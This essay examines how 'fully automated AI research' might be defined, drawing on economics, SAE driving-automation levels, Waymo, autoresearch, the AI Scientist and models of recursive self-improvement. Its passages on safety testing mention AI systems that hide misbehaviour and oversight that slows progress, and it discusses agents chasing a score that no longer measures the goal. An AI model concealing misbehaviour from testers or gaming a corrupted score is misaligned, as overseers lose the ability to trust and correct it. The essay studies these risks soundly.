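People can stay in work after machines have surpassed them at everything. If AI companies still employed researchers for their work ten years from now, that would not rule out that machines had fully taken over.

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith gives the example of a doctor. A certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces only $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 if the AI did electrical engineering instead. Leaving the medical work to the human and using the compute for engineering is then better, because together they produce $2,200. Economists say the human has a comparative advantage in medicine, because an hour she spends on it takes less value away from other work than an hour of the AI's time would.

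The doctor is worse than the AI at her job but still adds $200, so machines can be better at every task while people still add to the total. A laboratory full of human researchers could therefore count as fully automated if the definition requires only that machines be better at every task. Under a definition based on marginal product, it could count only if the company kept the researchers for some other reason, such as a legal requirement.

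Smith's argument is weaker for AI laboratories than for medicine. The doctor in his example uses no compute, but a researcher's experiments run on the same scarce chips as everyone else's. If the AI is better at choosing experiments, letting a person choose one wastes some compute, the company's scarcest resource. Comparative advantage would protect only the human work that needs little compute, such as reading reports.

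It also leaves out the compute spent on coordination. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that once AI can do all economically valuable work, wages will converge to the value of the compute needed to reproduce what a person does. In a laboratory with a thousand agents and one researcher whose work a single agent could do, keeping the researcher saves 0.1% of the agents' compute. If the agents spend 0.2% of it explaining things to the researcher, the laboratory is better off without that person. A related worry is that compute will become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. Smith replies that demand for AI will keep the value of compute high, but that would also make the agents' explanations more expensive.

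Smith acknowledges that comparative advantage did not save horses. They were still relatively good at pulling things when motor vehicles arrived, but land for stables and the time people spent caring for them had become more valuable for other purposes.

Even if Smith is right about the economy as a whole, the jobs left for people might be outside AI research. Restrepo expects compute to go first to the work that growth depends on most, which according to Fortune (2026) includes advancing science. People would be left with work that the economy could grow without, such as hospitality and crafts. AI research seems much more likely to be work that growth depends on.

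## The view that full automation holds only within stated conditions

On another view, a claim of full automation is incomplete without the conditions under which it holds, such as which problems the system works on, for how long, and what happens when it gets stuck. A system might need no help with one kind of research and constant help with another. A removal test doesn't show this difference because it gives one number for a company's entire research effort.

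People who build and regulate driverless cars have faced the same difficulty, since a car that needs no driver on a sunny day in Phoenix may need one in a snowstorm. Their terms also apply fairly well to research.

### The levels of driving automation

The usual terms come from *J3016* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. The German standards body DIN lists a revision project that began in August 2023 (*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*), but the 2021 edition is still current.

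SAE International first defines the driving task as steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to whatever is on it. The task doesn't include deciding where to go or when to leave, so a taxi that never chose its own destination could still reach the highest level of automation.

Every system from level 1 to level 4 has an operational design domain, meaning the conditions its makers designed it for. These can include road type, weather, time of day and geographical area. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

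| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches and responds | Who takes over on failure | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who stays ready | Limited |
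| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Levels 3 and 4 differ in the fallback, which is SAE International's term for the response when something breaks or the car is about to leave its domain. At level 3, the car alerts a person, who has to take over. A level 4 car may also alert its passenger, but if the passenger is asleep, the car must bring itself to a safe stop, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and turning on its hazard lights. It doesn't have to finish the trip, so a car that pulls over whenever it snows can still meet the requirements of level 4.

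Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the last column. Inside its domain, a level 4 system does everything a level 5 system does, and may well do it better. SAE International treats the domain as separate from how person and machine divide the work, and combines the two in one scale only for simplicity, so a higher level doesn't always mean a more capable system. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have counted as level 4 for decades, but a level 3 system that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build.

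SAE International reserves the word "full" for level 5. It considers "fully automated" incorrect for a vehicle that works only in one city centre, because someone who can't drive still couldn't make every trip that a driver can. Similarly, a company with no human researchers couldn't pursue every project its rivals can if its AI handled only some kinds of research. A developer who strictly followed the standard would therefore announce "high automation" of a named kind of research. A developer who prefers "full" can avoid misleading people by stating the conditions in the same sentence.

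### Waymo in 2026

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but only in certain areas, so they fit level 4. When a car meets a situation it can't handle, it can send a request for advice to a person in a remote office.

Remote assistance doesn't lower a car's level of automation, because SAE International distinguishes it from remote driving. In one of its examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to go ahead. The car still does all the driving. If the system sometimes relied on a remote person to take over in an emergency, it would be level 3.

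A level 4 fleet can therefore depend on people to finish its trips, as long as it can stop safely without them. A removal test would detect this dependence. If one trip in fifty needed advice and nobody was there to give it, the retained rate would be at most 0.98, and it could be much lower if the stopped cars blocked the others. AI research could work similarly, with agents that never need supervision but often need a hint.

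In November 2026, California reduced the territory where Waymo's cars could drive. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways from November 11. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

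The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and commercial service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

The ban did not change the cars' software, and they were no worse at driving, but a passenger trip down Highway 101 that was legal on November 10 was not legal two days later. Anyone who had described Waymo's service as fully automated "including freeways" would still have had to change the description.

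A legal ban doesn't change the domain a system was designed for. SAE International says that a level 5 car would remain level 5 if the law kept it out of Canada and Mexico. It helps to distinguish the domain a system was designed for from the domain where people allow it to work. If an AI company began to require approval for large training runs, it could no longer claim that its agents did them unattended, however capable the agents were.

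In Waymo's case the legal limit was a response to a technical problem. Under guidance from the University of York, developers have to demonstrate that a vehicle operates safely within its stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The cars failed to detect that they were leaving the freeway domain if construction closures lay outside it, or failed to drive properly within the domain if closures lay inside. Stating the domain did not prevent the failure, but it does make clear what went wrong.

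### A specification for AI research

For a car, the conditions are mostly physical. For a research system, a useful specification would cover at least the following:

- *Type of problem.* Making training code faster is a different job from finding out why a model behaves badly.
- *Score.* Some problems have a fixed measure of success that the system can't alter. For others, somebody has to judge the result.
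- *Compute budget.* A method that helps in a five-minute experiment on one chip may not help in a three-month run on thousands.
- *Length of run.* Faults can build up over weeks that nobody would see overnight.
- *Fallback.* The system might ask for help when it is stuck, try something else, or save its work and stop.

The score is probably the condition that matters most. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that help to improve themselves or other AI. It mainly distinguishes systems that improve against a fixed external measure from systems that can also change what counts as an improvement. Nearly all the papers are about the first kind. Improvement was strongest where a reliable check exists, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and weakest where the only check is the model's own judgment. A specification should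 therefore state whether the system has a check and what kind it is.

Chen and colleagues separately classify systems by what people do. A person may review every change, or only audit results and decide what to deploy, or do neither. This classification is closer to how SAE International's levels divide work, and people's role could change while the domain stayed the same.

For the sparse-attention project, a complete claim might read: "The system tests ways of skipping comparisons in language models with up to a billion parameters. It measures prediction error on a fixed set of texts that it can't edit. It may use 64 chips for up to five days without supervision. If ten experiments in a row fail for reasons it can't identify, it restores the last working version, releases the chips and reports that it has stopped." A reader could check each part of this claim, which would be much harder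 to do with "Our AI does its own architecture research."

The last sentence of the specification describes the equivalent of a car pulling over. An agent that kept the chips busy while it waited for an engineer to diagnose the fault would be closer to level 3, since the engineer would have to be available. Stopping is also less reliably safe in research than on a road. A parked car does little further harm, but other agents may keep building on a false result after the agent that reported it has stopped.

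### Autoresearch and the AI Scientist

Two systems from the research literature and the open-source community show what this kind of specification adds.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch in March 2026. It gives a coding agent a small working program that trains a language model on one graphics chip. The agent changes the program, trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the previous version. Then it tries another change. At twelve experiments an hour, it can run about a hundred overnight.

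Karpathy supplied the starting program, a page of written instructions, and the test, which the agent may not edit. In a run of about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy then checked that these also worked on a larger model. Together they cut the time it needed to reach the performance of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%.

Nobody has to do anything during such a run. Within its conditions this is close to level 4, but the fallback is incomplete. The agent can recover from a crashed experiment by abandoning it, but its instructions are to keep going until someone interrupts it, even if it runs out of ideas. It also can't tell when it has left its domain. If a change helped only because each experiment lasted five minutes, the score would still improve. Karpathy ruled this out by checking the changes on the larger model.

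The AI Scientist, which Chris Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, takes on much more of the research process. It proposes an idea, searches for similar work, writes and runs the code, plots the results and writes a paper, which an AI reviewer then rates. In one trial, the team gave it the topic of a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. They chose three of the resulting papers and, with the organisers' consent, submitted them without editing the text. One paper, which reported that a training method had failed to help, received scores high enough for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as they had planned.

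| | Autoresearch | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Type of problem | Improving the training code of a small language model | Machine-learning ideas that it can test in software |
| Score | Prediction error on fixed text | An AI reviewer's rating of the paper |
| Length of run | Until someone stops it | Until it finishes a paper |
| When stuck | Discards the change and tries another | Tries to repair the code or follows another line |
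| What people supplied | Starting code, test and instructions | The topic, and the choice of papers to submit |
| What came out | About 20 useful changes from about 700 | One paper of three good enough for a workshop |

The AI Scientist has the wider domain, but the claim that it works unattended is weaker. People chose which three papers to submit, and deciding which results are worth showing is part of a researcher's job. One of the three was accepted, but the rate for all the papers the system wrote would probably have been lower. Conference workshops also accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conferences do. A fair description is that the system wrote complete papers by itself and people then found one that met a modest standard.

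Autoresearch could avoid human selection because its score did the selecting. This came at the price of a much smaller domain.

### Where the comparison with driving is weak

SAE International's driving automation levels allocate responsibility and don't measure ability. The manufacturer assigns a level according to what it designed the system to do, and SAE International thinks no set of tests could conclusively verify that level. A system designed for level 5 wouldn't drop to level 4 because it couldn't handle a particular road. Similarly, a level 4 car on trial doesn't become level 2 when a test driver supervises it. On Epoch AI's scale, by contrast, an engineer's approval is enough to keep an agent at 4. An AI company that assigned levels by design, as car manufacturers do, could announce automation that mostly fails.

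This is a real limitation, but a stated division of responsibility is still useful because it establishes what to measure. If a company says that its agents need nobody watching them for five days, every emergency call to an engineer during that time counts against the claim. The measurements themselves have to come from elsewhere. California's regulators, for example, looked at what Waymo's cars had done in construction zones and did not dispute their level of automation.

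Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, argue that the levels also confuse people by putting a system's capabilities, its domain and the human's role on one scale. SAE International intends the numbers as names for categories, but nearly everyone reads them as a ranking, and some manufacturers advertise "Level 2+". The paper proposes describing the system's capabilities and domain separately from the human's responsibilities. Its new evidence is thin, coming mainly from a workshop with seven experts, but the argument doesn't depend much on that evidence. The proposal also suits AI research, where a single number would hide whether a developer had widened the system's domain or removed human supervisors.

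A more serious difficulty is that research looks for things nobody knows yet. Engineers can list the roads and weather a self-driving car will encounter, but if researchers could list everything a project would turn up, they wouldn't need to do the project. So it seems that nobody can state a research system's domain in advance.

However, a domain doesn't have to list its contents. A car's domain includes "city streets in daylight" without naming every pedestrian, and autoresearch's domain doesn't name the 700 changes. Karpathy fixed the form of the problem by specifying which file the agent could edit, how long each trial lasted and how to score it. This works as long as the surprises stay within that form. Suppose an agent that is trying to lower prediction error discovers that the test texts also appear in the training data. The score no longer measures how well the model predicts new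 text, so the agent should fix the test instead of continuing to improve the score. A car can usually determine from a map whether it is on a freeway, but an agent may have no comparable signal that its score has stopped measuring what people wanted. The most interesting discoveries may be those that take the agent outside its domain, so a stated domain provides much less assurance for exploratory research than for driving.

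Developers can also make the claim trivially true by defining the domain narrowly enough. A script that tries a thousand learning rates and keeps the best has "fully automated AI research" for one kind of problem, one score and one night, and such scripts have existed for decades. Airport shuttles similarly qualify as level 4. Readers can see that the claim is trivial if the conditions are repeated with it, but people often leave them out. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that, before the first level 3 car had reached the European market, 92% of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car.

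A company could reduce this problem by also reporting how much of its research falls inside the domain. If agents work unattended on problems that take up 5% of its compute, the claim is true but covers little of the research. The share could miss an essential task that only people can do, as an average task rating could. Still, a domain that grows from 5% to 60% of a company's research over a year would be informative even if the company never reached level 5.

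Under SAE International's definition, a level 5 car has to cope only with conditions in which a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. In a white-out or a flood, it may pull over and wait. Some people doubt that level 5 is possible because even human drivers can't drive everywhere, but the definition doesn't require a car to do so. An equivalent research system could give up on problems that human researchers can't solve, so "no stated conditions" wouldn't mean that it could solve everything.

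The comparison requires a human standard, which is harder to choose in research than in driving. Most drivers can manage most roads, but hardly any AI researcher could do all of the sixty-odd tasks on Epoch AI's list. If the standard is a typical specialist in each task, a system could reach level 5 while the best researchers at the leading companies still had better ideas. If the standard is the combined abilities of those companies' staff, the system would have to match the best of them at every task.

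## The view that automation is a matter of degree

A claim of full automation, even when its conditions are spelled out, assumes that automation can be completed. Some people doubt this, and expect AI's role in research to keep growing and people's role to keep changing with no point at which the process is complete. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a research scientist at a leading AI company complains that people treat self-improving AI as all or nothing, as if somebody will one day get it to work. The change seems "much more gradual" to this scientist.

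### New tasks replace old ones

Epoch AI's list of sixty-odd tasks describes AI research as people do it today. When agents take over some of those tasks, researchers take on others, such as deciding which of a hundred overnight reports from agents to believe. CSET calls this the "expanding pie" model, in which progress may be very fast but keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make.

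Suppose people at a company do 60 tasks. Each year AI takes over a third of the tasks people still do, and five new ones appear that only people can do. The number of human tasks falls to 45 after one year and 35 after two, but it never drops below 15. After ten years AI does 59 of the original 60, while people do about 16 tasks, nearly all of them new. A definition of full automation based on the original list would be nearly met, even though the company would still depend on its staff.

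This result holds only if the new tasks need people. If AI could do them as soon as they appeared, people would have about one task left after ten years and soon none. CSET also describes a model in which faster progress quickly overcomes each remaining bottleneck. In the past, new tasks mostly went to people because machines could do only what engineers had built them for. An agent that has learned 59 different research tasks has a better chance of doing a sixtieth. People might always have some tasks left, but the history of other machines may be a poor guide to whether they will.

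### Faster progress comes before the end point

Many people care about full automation because it could make AI improve much faster, but this speedup could happen while people still do essential work. METR made this point in criticizing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating the activities that research requires, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for the time being.

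METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dramatic acceleration. If a company's AI agents did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, while people still chose the overall direction, progress could speed up enormously. Yet the company's retained rate might be zero, if the agents could do nothing useful without that direction.

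METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied less on Anthropic's staff survey than on its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thought that by the autumn Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Yet Anthropic did not count any measured part of its research as fully autonomous.

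The estimate is quite uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

### Feedback with people still in the loop

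The feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion may not need full automation. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the largest effects if AI research is fully automated, but they point out that AI can also improve its successors by selecting or creating their training data, which they think is plausibly happening already. An explosion would then depend on whether each improvement leads to a bigger one or a smaller one.

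Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with four quantities:

- *Gain* (a) is how much a small rise in AI's research ability would increase later research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- *Closure* (χ) is the fraction of that gain, from 0 to 1, that survives testing, training and deployment.
- *Hardening* (σ) is how much the same small rise reduces the productivity of further research, because the easier discoveries have gone.
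- *Delay* (τ) is the time before an improvement comes back as greater research productivity.

The first three give a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each infected person infects:

R = χa / σ

The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if R is below 1.

Suppose a small improvement makes further research 2% less productive through hardening, but would make it 3% more productive if all the gain got through. With a closure of 0.5, only 1.5% gets through, so R is 0.75 and the effect fades. With a closure of 0.8, 2.4% gets through and R is 1.2. The company could have raised closure from 0.5 to 0.8 by organising its human reviewers better, without automating anything more. Burtsev notes that closure can be high with many people involved if they evaluate and adopt AI's contributions efficiently.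 It can also be low in a highly autonomous process whose results keep failing their tests.

The delay doesn't affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how quickly anyone would notice. If R is 1.2 and the delay is half a year, the effect of an improvement grows by at most 20% every half-year, so it takes nearly two years to double, however much compute the company buys, unless the company shortens the delay. A company just past the critical point could look much like one making ordinary progress, and a company below it could progress quickly because it has more chips and researchers.

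Burtsev illustrates this with simulated futures. Without feedback, AI reaches an assumed human-level mark in 24 years. With weak feedback that never reaches the critical point, it takes about 21 years. With somewhat stronger feedback, it takes about 13 years, and R rises above 1 for a while but falls back well before AI reaches the mark. Burtsev chose these settings to show different kinds of behaviour, and nobody has yet estimated gain, closure or hardening directly.

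Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arrive at a similar threshold and try to estimate how close AI is to it. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating with human labour and compute held constant, so people can remain part of the process. By their calculation, each one-point rise on an index of AI ability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, though they think it has been rising. They add that full automation wouldn't guarantee acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might increase too quickly for progress to speed up.

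These models are good evidence that full automation does not mark the start of self-sustaining acceleration. They still have a sharp threshold at R = 1, but a company could cross it without changing anyone's job. Burtsev also allows that human review may become a bottleneck as the volume of AI's work grows. In that case, a company might reach the critical point with people still involved but find it hard to stay above it.

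### Red lines drift away from the danger

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to discuss the automation of AI research, and 25 agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven of the interviewees worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed.

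One participant, a forecaster at a nonprofit, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" covers what people fear, but it's hard to tell when a company has broken it. A ban on models that score above 80% on some test of research skills would be much easier to enforce. But a model that scored 75% might still set off an explosion, and one that scored 90% might be good only at the test.

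Anthropic made this trade-off when it replaced its entry-level threshold with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which is closer to the danger but harder to measure. In August, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the speed had doubled (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

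Other participants worried about timing. A scientist at a leading company thought AI might reach a fixed threshold and it might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". A former employee of a leading company said that a threshold set too early could handicap useful work, while one set too late would be useless. Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. Reports on how much research AI does would let governments adapt as things changed.

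The sample wasn't random, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, so it can't show how common these opinions are. The interviewers also defined the technology broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. Today's systems meet that definition, so some participants may have been discussing an imminent milestone and others a distant one.

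### What evidence can settle in advance

It may be hard to tell in advance whether AI research is approaching a definite end point. The participants in CSET's workshop mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. CSET concluded that it would be difficult to determine from early evidence which camp was right, because each could explain away the other's evidence.

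For example, when AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, the first camp could blame poor software tools that someone would soon fix, while the second could see a lack of general intelligence. When AI took over more research tasks, the first camp could expect the trend to continue. The second could reply that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so AI would still run into another obstacle.

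Evidence about the hardest tasks may also come late. CSET ranks research work in four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. In January 2026 it knew of no benchmarks for the top two, and warned that there might be little data on them until shortly before full automation. Layoffs could come even later, since a company can sideline its researchers before it dismisses them.

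Evidence about the degree of automation is easier to get than evidence about whether it is full. The speed at which AI moves through the lower levels gives some indication of when it might reach the highest. Companies could report how often people step in and how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed. They could also record whether their staff keep taking on new kinds of work that AI can't do, which would test the expanding-pie model directly. In the example with 60 tasks, the outcome depended on the five new ones added each year. A practical advantage of thinking in degrees is that none of these measurements requires agreement on where full automation begins. There may still be a threshold that nobody can identify in advance.

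### Why a line may still be needed

Full automation can have a vague boundary and still have clear cases on both sides. A company is not fully automated if its research would stop within weeks without its staff, but it surely is if its staff left five years ago and its models have improved just as quickly ever since. Many companies may spend years somewhere in between, when a description of what people still do will be more useful than a yes or no.

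Laws and forecasts need a cut-off even when the change they deal with is gradual. People don't suddenly acquire the judgement to vote on their eighteenth birthday, but election officials have to know who can vote. Similarly, someone who asks for a forecast of full automation must say what would make the forecast correct, as Cotra does with her 25% figure. Reporting requirements need a cut-off too, because a government has to decide which companies must report and when.

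Using more than one cut-off can help, because less then depends on exactly where each one is set. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes two thresholds, each with its own measurable indicators and precautions for developers to take beforehand.

Thinking in degrees may be most misleading when automation is nearly complete, because it makes going from 98% to 99% automated look much like going from 50% to 51%. If thousands of fast agents are waiting for one person's decision, automating that decision could speed up research more than automating any earlier task did. One of the scientists Field and colleagues interviewed expected such a threshold, arguing that human time would "drop out" as a constraint on progress once models could evaluate their own answers.

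In Burtsev's terms, removing slow human reviewers could raise closure enough to push R above 1 in a single step. It could also lower closure if the reviewers had been catching mistakes that the agents missed.

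## Which work belongs to AI research and development

Anyone who sets a cut-off for full automation also has to decide which work it applies to. Agents write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but people still buy training data, hire staff, negotiate contracts and replace broken chips. Some definitions of AI research exclude all of these human tasks, while others include even chip manufacturing.

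The same system can pass or fail depending on this choice. Imagine a company that would average 10 points of progress a month over two years with everyone at work. Removal tests on larger and larger groups might give these results:

| Boundary | Who leaves | Progress without them | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and experiments | People who write code and run experiments | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Technical staff | Also those who choose experiments and interpret results | 8 | 0.80 |
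| Whole company | Also lawyers, recruiters, finance staff and data buyers | 5 | 0.50 |
| Supply chain | Also workers in chip factories, power plants and construction | 2 | 0.20 |

By Cotra's 25% standard, the company has fully automated its research under the first two boundaries but not the other two, even though its AI is the same in every row.

### Who uses which boundary

The narrowest boundary is in the *Timelines Forecast* of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about the arrival of AI far more capable than people. The forecast's "superhuman coder" implements experiments 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, but doesn't have to think of them or decide which matter most. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, now uses a less demanding milestone. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), an "Automated Coder" working alone is as productive as a project's human coders would be without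 AI. This is roughly Cotra's parity, applied only to coding.

The AI Futures Project has another milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", for technical staff as a whole. This AI can also match the best human researcher at choosing experiments and learning from them. The project models the time between the two milestones separately, because AI that codes perfectly might still choose poor experiments. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and experiment selection as one kind of task, so its forecast doesn't distinguish the two milestones. Cotra's 25% standard and Anthropic's replacement threshold also cover only technical staff.

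Few forecasts cover the whole company. CSET lists fundraising, hiring, buying hardware and managing offices as functions that research depends on, but separates them from the core work. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, comes closer to including them. It measures AI's contribution by how much faster a company's employees would have to work to provide the same benefit. Taken literally, "employees" includes lawyers and recruiters, but not contractors.

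How much fundraisers and lawyers matter depends on how long they are away. A company with enough money for a year could do without fundraisers for that long, but without lawyers it might have to stop training as soon as it needed a new licence for data.

CSET's definition of AI R&D includes designing and manufacturing better hardware where this improves AI. By this definition, an engineer who improves a chip factory may be doing AI R&D, while the person at an AI company who orders the chips is only supporting it.

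Greenblatt leaves out hardware research as a "pragmatic simplification", and the AI Futures Project doesn't model it either. The project's model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, raised this to 60%, partly because AI might also automate hardware research and production in that time.

### If the researchers leave and the data contractors stay

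AI companies also depend on many people they don't employ. Mercor, a startup that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). They include lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs, who grade models' answers, as Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

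*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a project in which several hundred contractors wrote requests that people might make of a chatbot. For each request, they spent hours writing an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made it ideal. A computer can check whether code runs, so models can learn programming by trial and error. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria for judging them.

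Suppose a company's technical staff all leave but 5,000 contractors stay. The company's AI agents find that their model gives poor tax advice, order 10,000 graded examples from a data supplier, and train the model on them. Progress continues at 90% of its old pace. If the contractors then leave too, the model keeps improving at programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but hardly improves at tax or medicine. Progress might still be at 90% of its old pace on a programming benchmark but at only 30% on a test of professional work.

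By Cotra's standard, the company fully automated its research when the technical staff left, because contractors aren't technical staff. This is reasonable, since the contractors in the Chinese article didn't know whose model they were training or what the project was for, and they didn't decide what to try next. They were a little like patients in a drug trial, who aren't researchers even though the trial can't happen without them.

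However, CSET includes collecting datasets among the tasks of research engineers, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) treats it as part of designing experiments. Writing criteria for a good answer is also similar to designing a benchmark, which CSET considers a research scientist's job. If this work counts as research when employees do it, outsourcing it doesn't automate it. Otherwise, a company could claim full automation after dismissing its researchers and rehiring them through an agency.

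The company seems best described as having automated its decisions and experiments but not its supply of data. How much the contractors matter depends on the purpose of the definition. Needing them would do little to protect against someone who stole the model, because a thief with enough money could hire contractors too. It could do much more to slow an intelligence explosion, at least in subjects without automatic checks, because contractors need hours for each task however fast the agents work.

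So far, demand for this work has grown as AI has taken over more of the coding. The Information reported that Mercor's gross revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and that about 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor may have won customers from rivals, so its revenue is only weak evidence about the whole industry.

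Forecasters have paid little attention to data generation and curation. Only two of the researchers Owen interviewed for Epoch AI in 2024 named either as promising to automate. The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and Lifland lengthened his forecast partly because data might be a bottleneck.

### When AI makes the training data

AI now makes and grades much of the training data. An employee of a leading company told CSET's workshop that he had used AI tools to create about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made alone. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, and an environment gives it tasks and a way to score the results. It isn't obvious whether the AI that made these environments was doing research labour or was just part of the training process.

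By Greenblatt's definition, AI doubles research labour if it is as useful to a company as having its employees work twice as fast. In a reply to Greenblatt's post, one reader pointed out that companies train reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, partly on data that earlier models generate or grade. Without those earlier models the method might not work at all, and employees who worked twice as fast might not be able to make up for their absence. In that case even an old model such as GPT-4.1 may already have more than doubled research labour, though hardly anyone would call it an automated researcher.

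Greenblatt replied that the definition covers only work that employees might or typically would do. It couldn't include all AI-generated data, because a model generates data whenever it attempts a task in reinforcement learning. Greenblatt admitted that this makes the definition less precise.

The thousand environments illustrate the lost precision. Suppose the employee could have made 20 by hand in the same time. If all thousand count, the AI did the work of 50 people. But the company would probably never have paid 50 people to make environments, so under Greenblatt's clarification the AI may have replaced the work of only one or two.

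Greenblatt also offered a narrower definition, based on how much more productive AI makes research engineers. Experimenters could measure this by comparing engineers with and without AI. The same reader objected that an AI might help engineers only a little but be so good at mass-producing environments that it set off an intelligence explosion. Another suggestion in the discussion was to require either that AI double the labour people would otherwise do or that overall progress be more than 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pair their thresholds in a similar way.

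This problem affects parity more than the retained rate. Removing people would not stop the machines from making data, but parity also depends on how well people would do without AI. If "without AI" means no model may generate or grade training data, people might make so little progress that AI would reach parity almost as soon as it reached adequacy. If it means only that people would lose their AI assistants, parity could come years later.

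### Repairs, safety tests, users and laboratories

Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes keeping large clusters of chips working. An agent can detect a faulty chip and move its work elsewhere, but somebody has to go into the building to replace the chip. Eth and Davidson's definition excludes this job because it isn't remote. Excluding it makes little difference in a short test. But if 1% of a company's chips failed each month and nobody replaced them, 89% would still work after a year and 55% after five years.

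CSET defines AI R&D as work that improves capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also includes safety and security research. A company whose agents did everything except test for dangerous behaviour would therefore have fully automated AI R&D only under CSET's definition. Safety work may also be harder to speed up, because it is hard to tell whether safety has improved when a system hides its misbehaviour. In a removal test that measures only capabilities, dismissing the safety testers might even raise the rate of progress, especially if company rules require their approval, and their checks would then look like a hindrance.

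Users also contribute to AI development. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so while performing real tasks inside real organisations. Someone who corrects an AI's travel booking helps improve the system, much as a paid contractor would. But she is only trying to book a trip, and if her correction counted as research, almost everyone would be a researcher.

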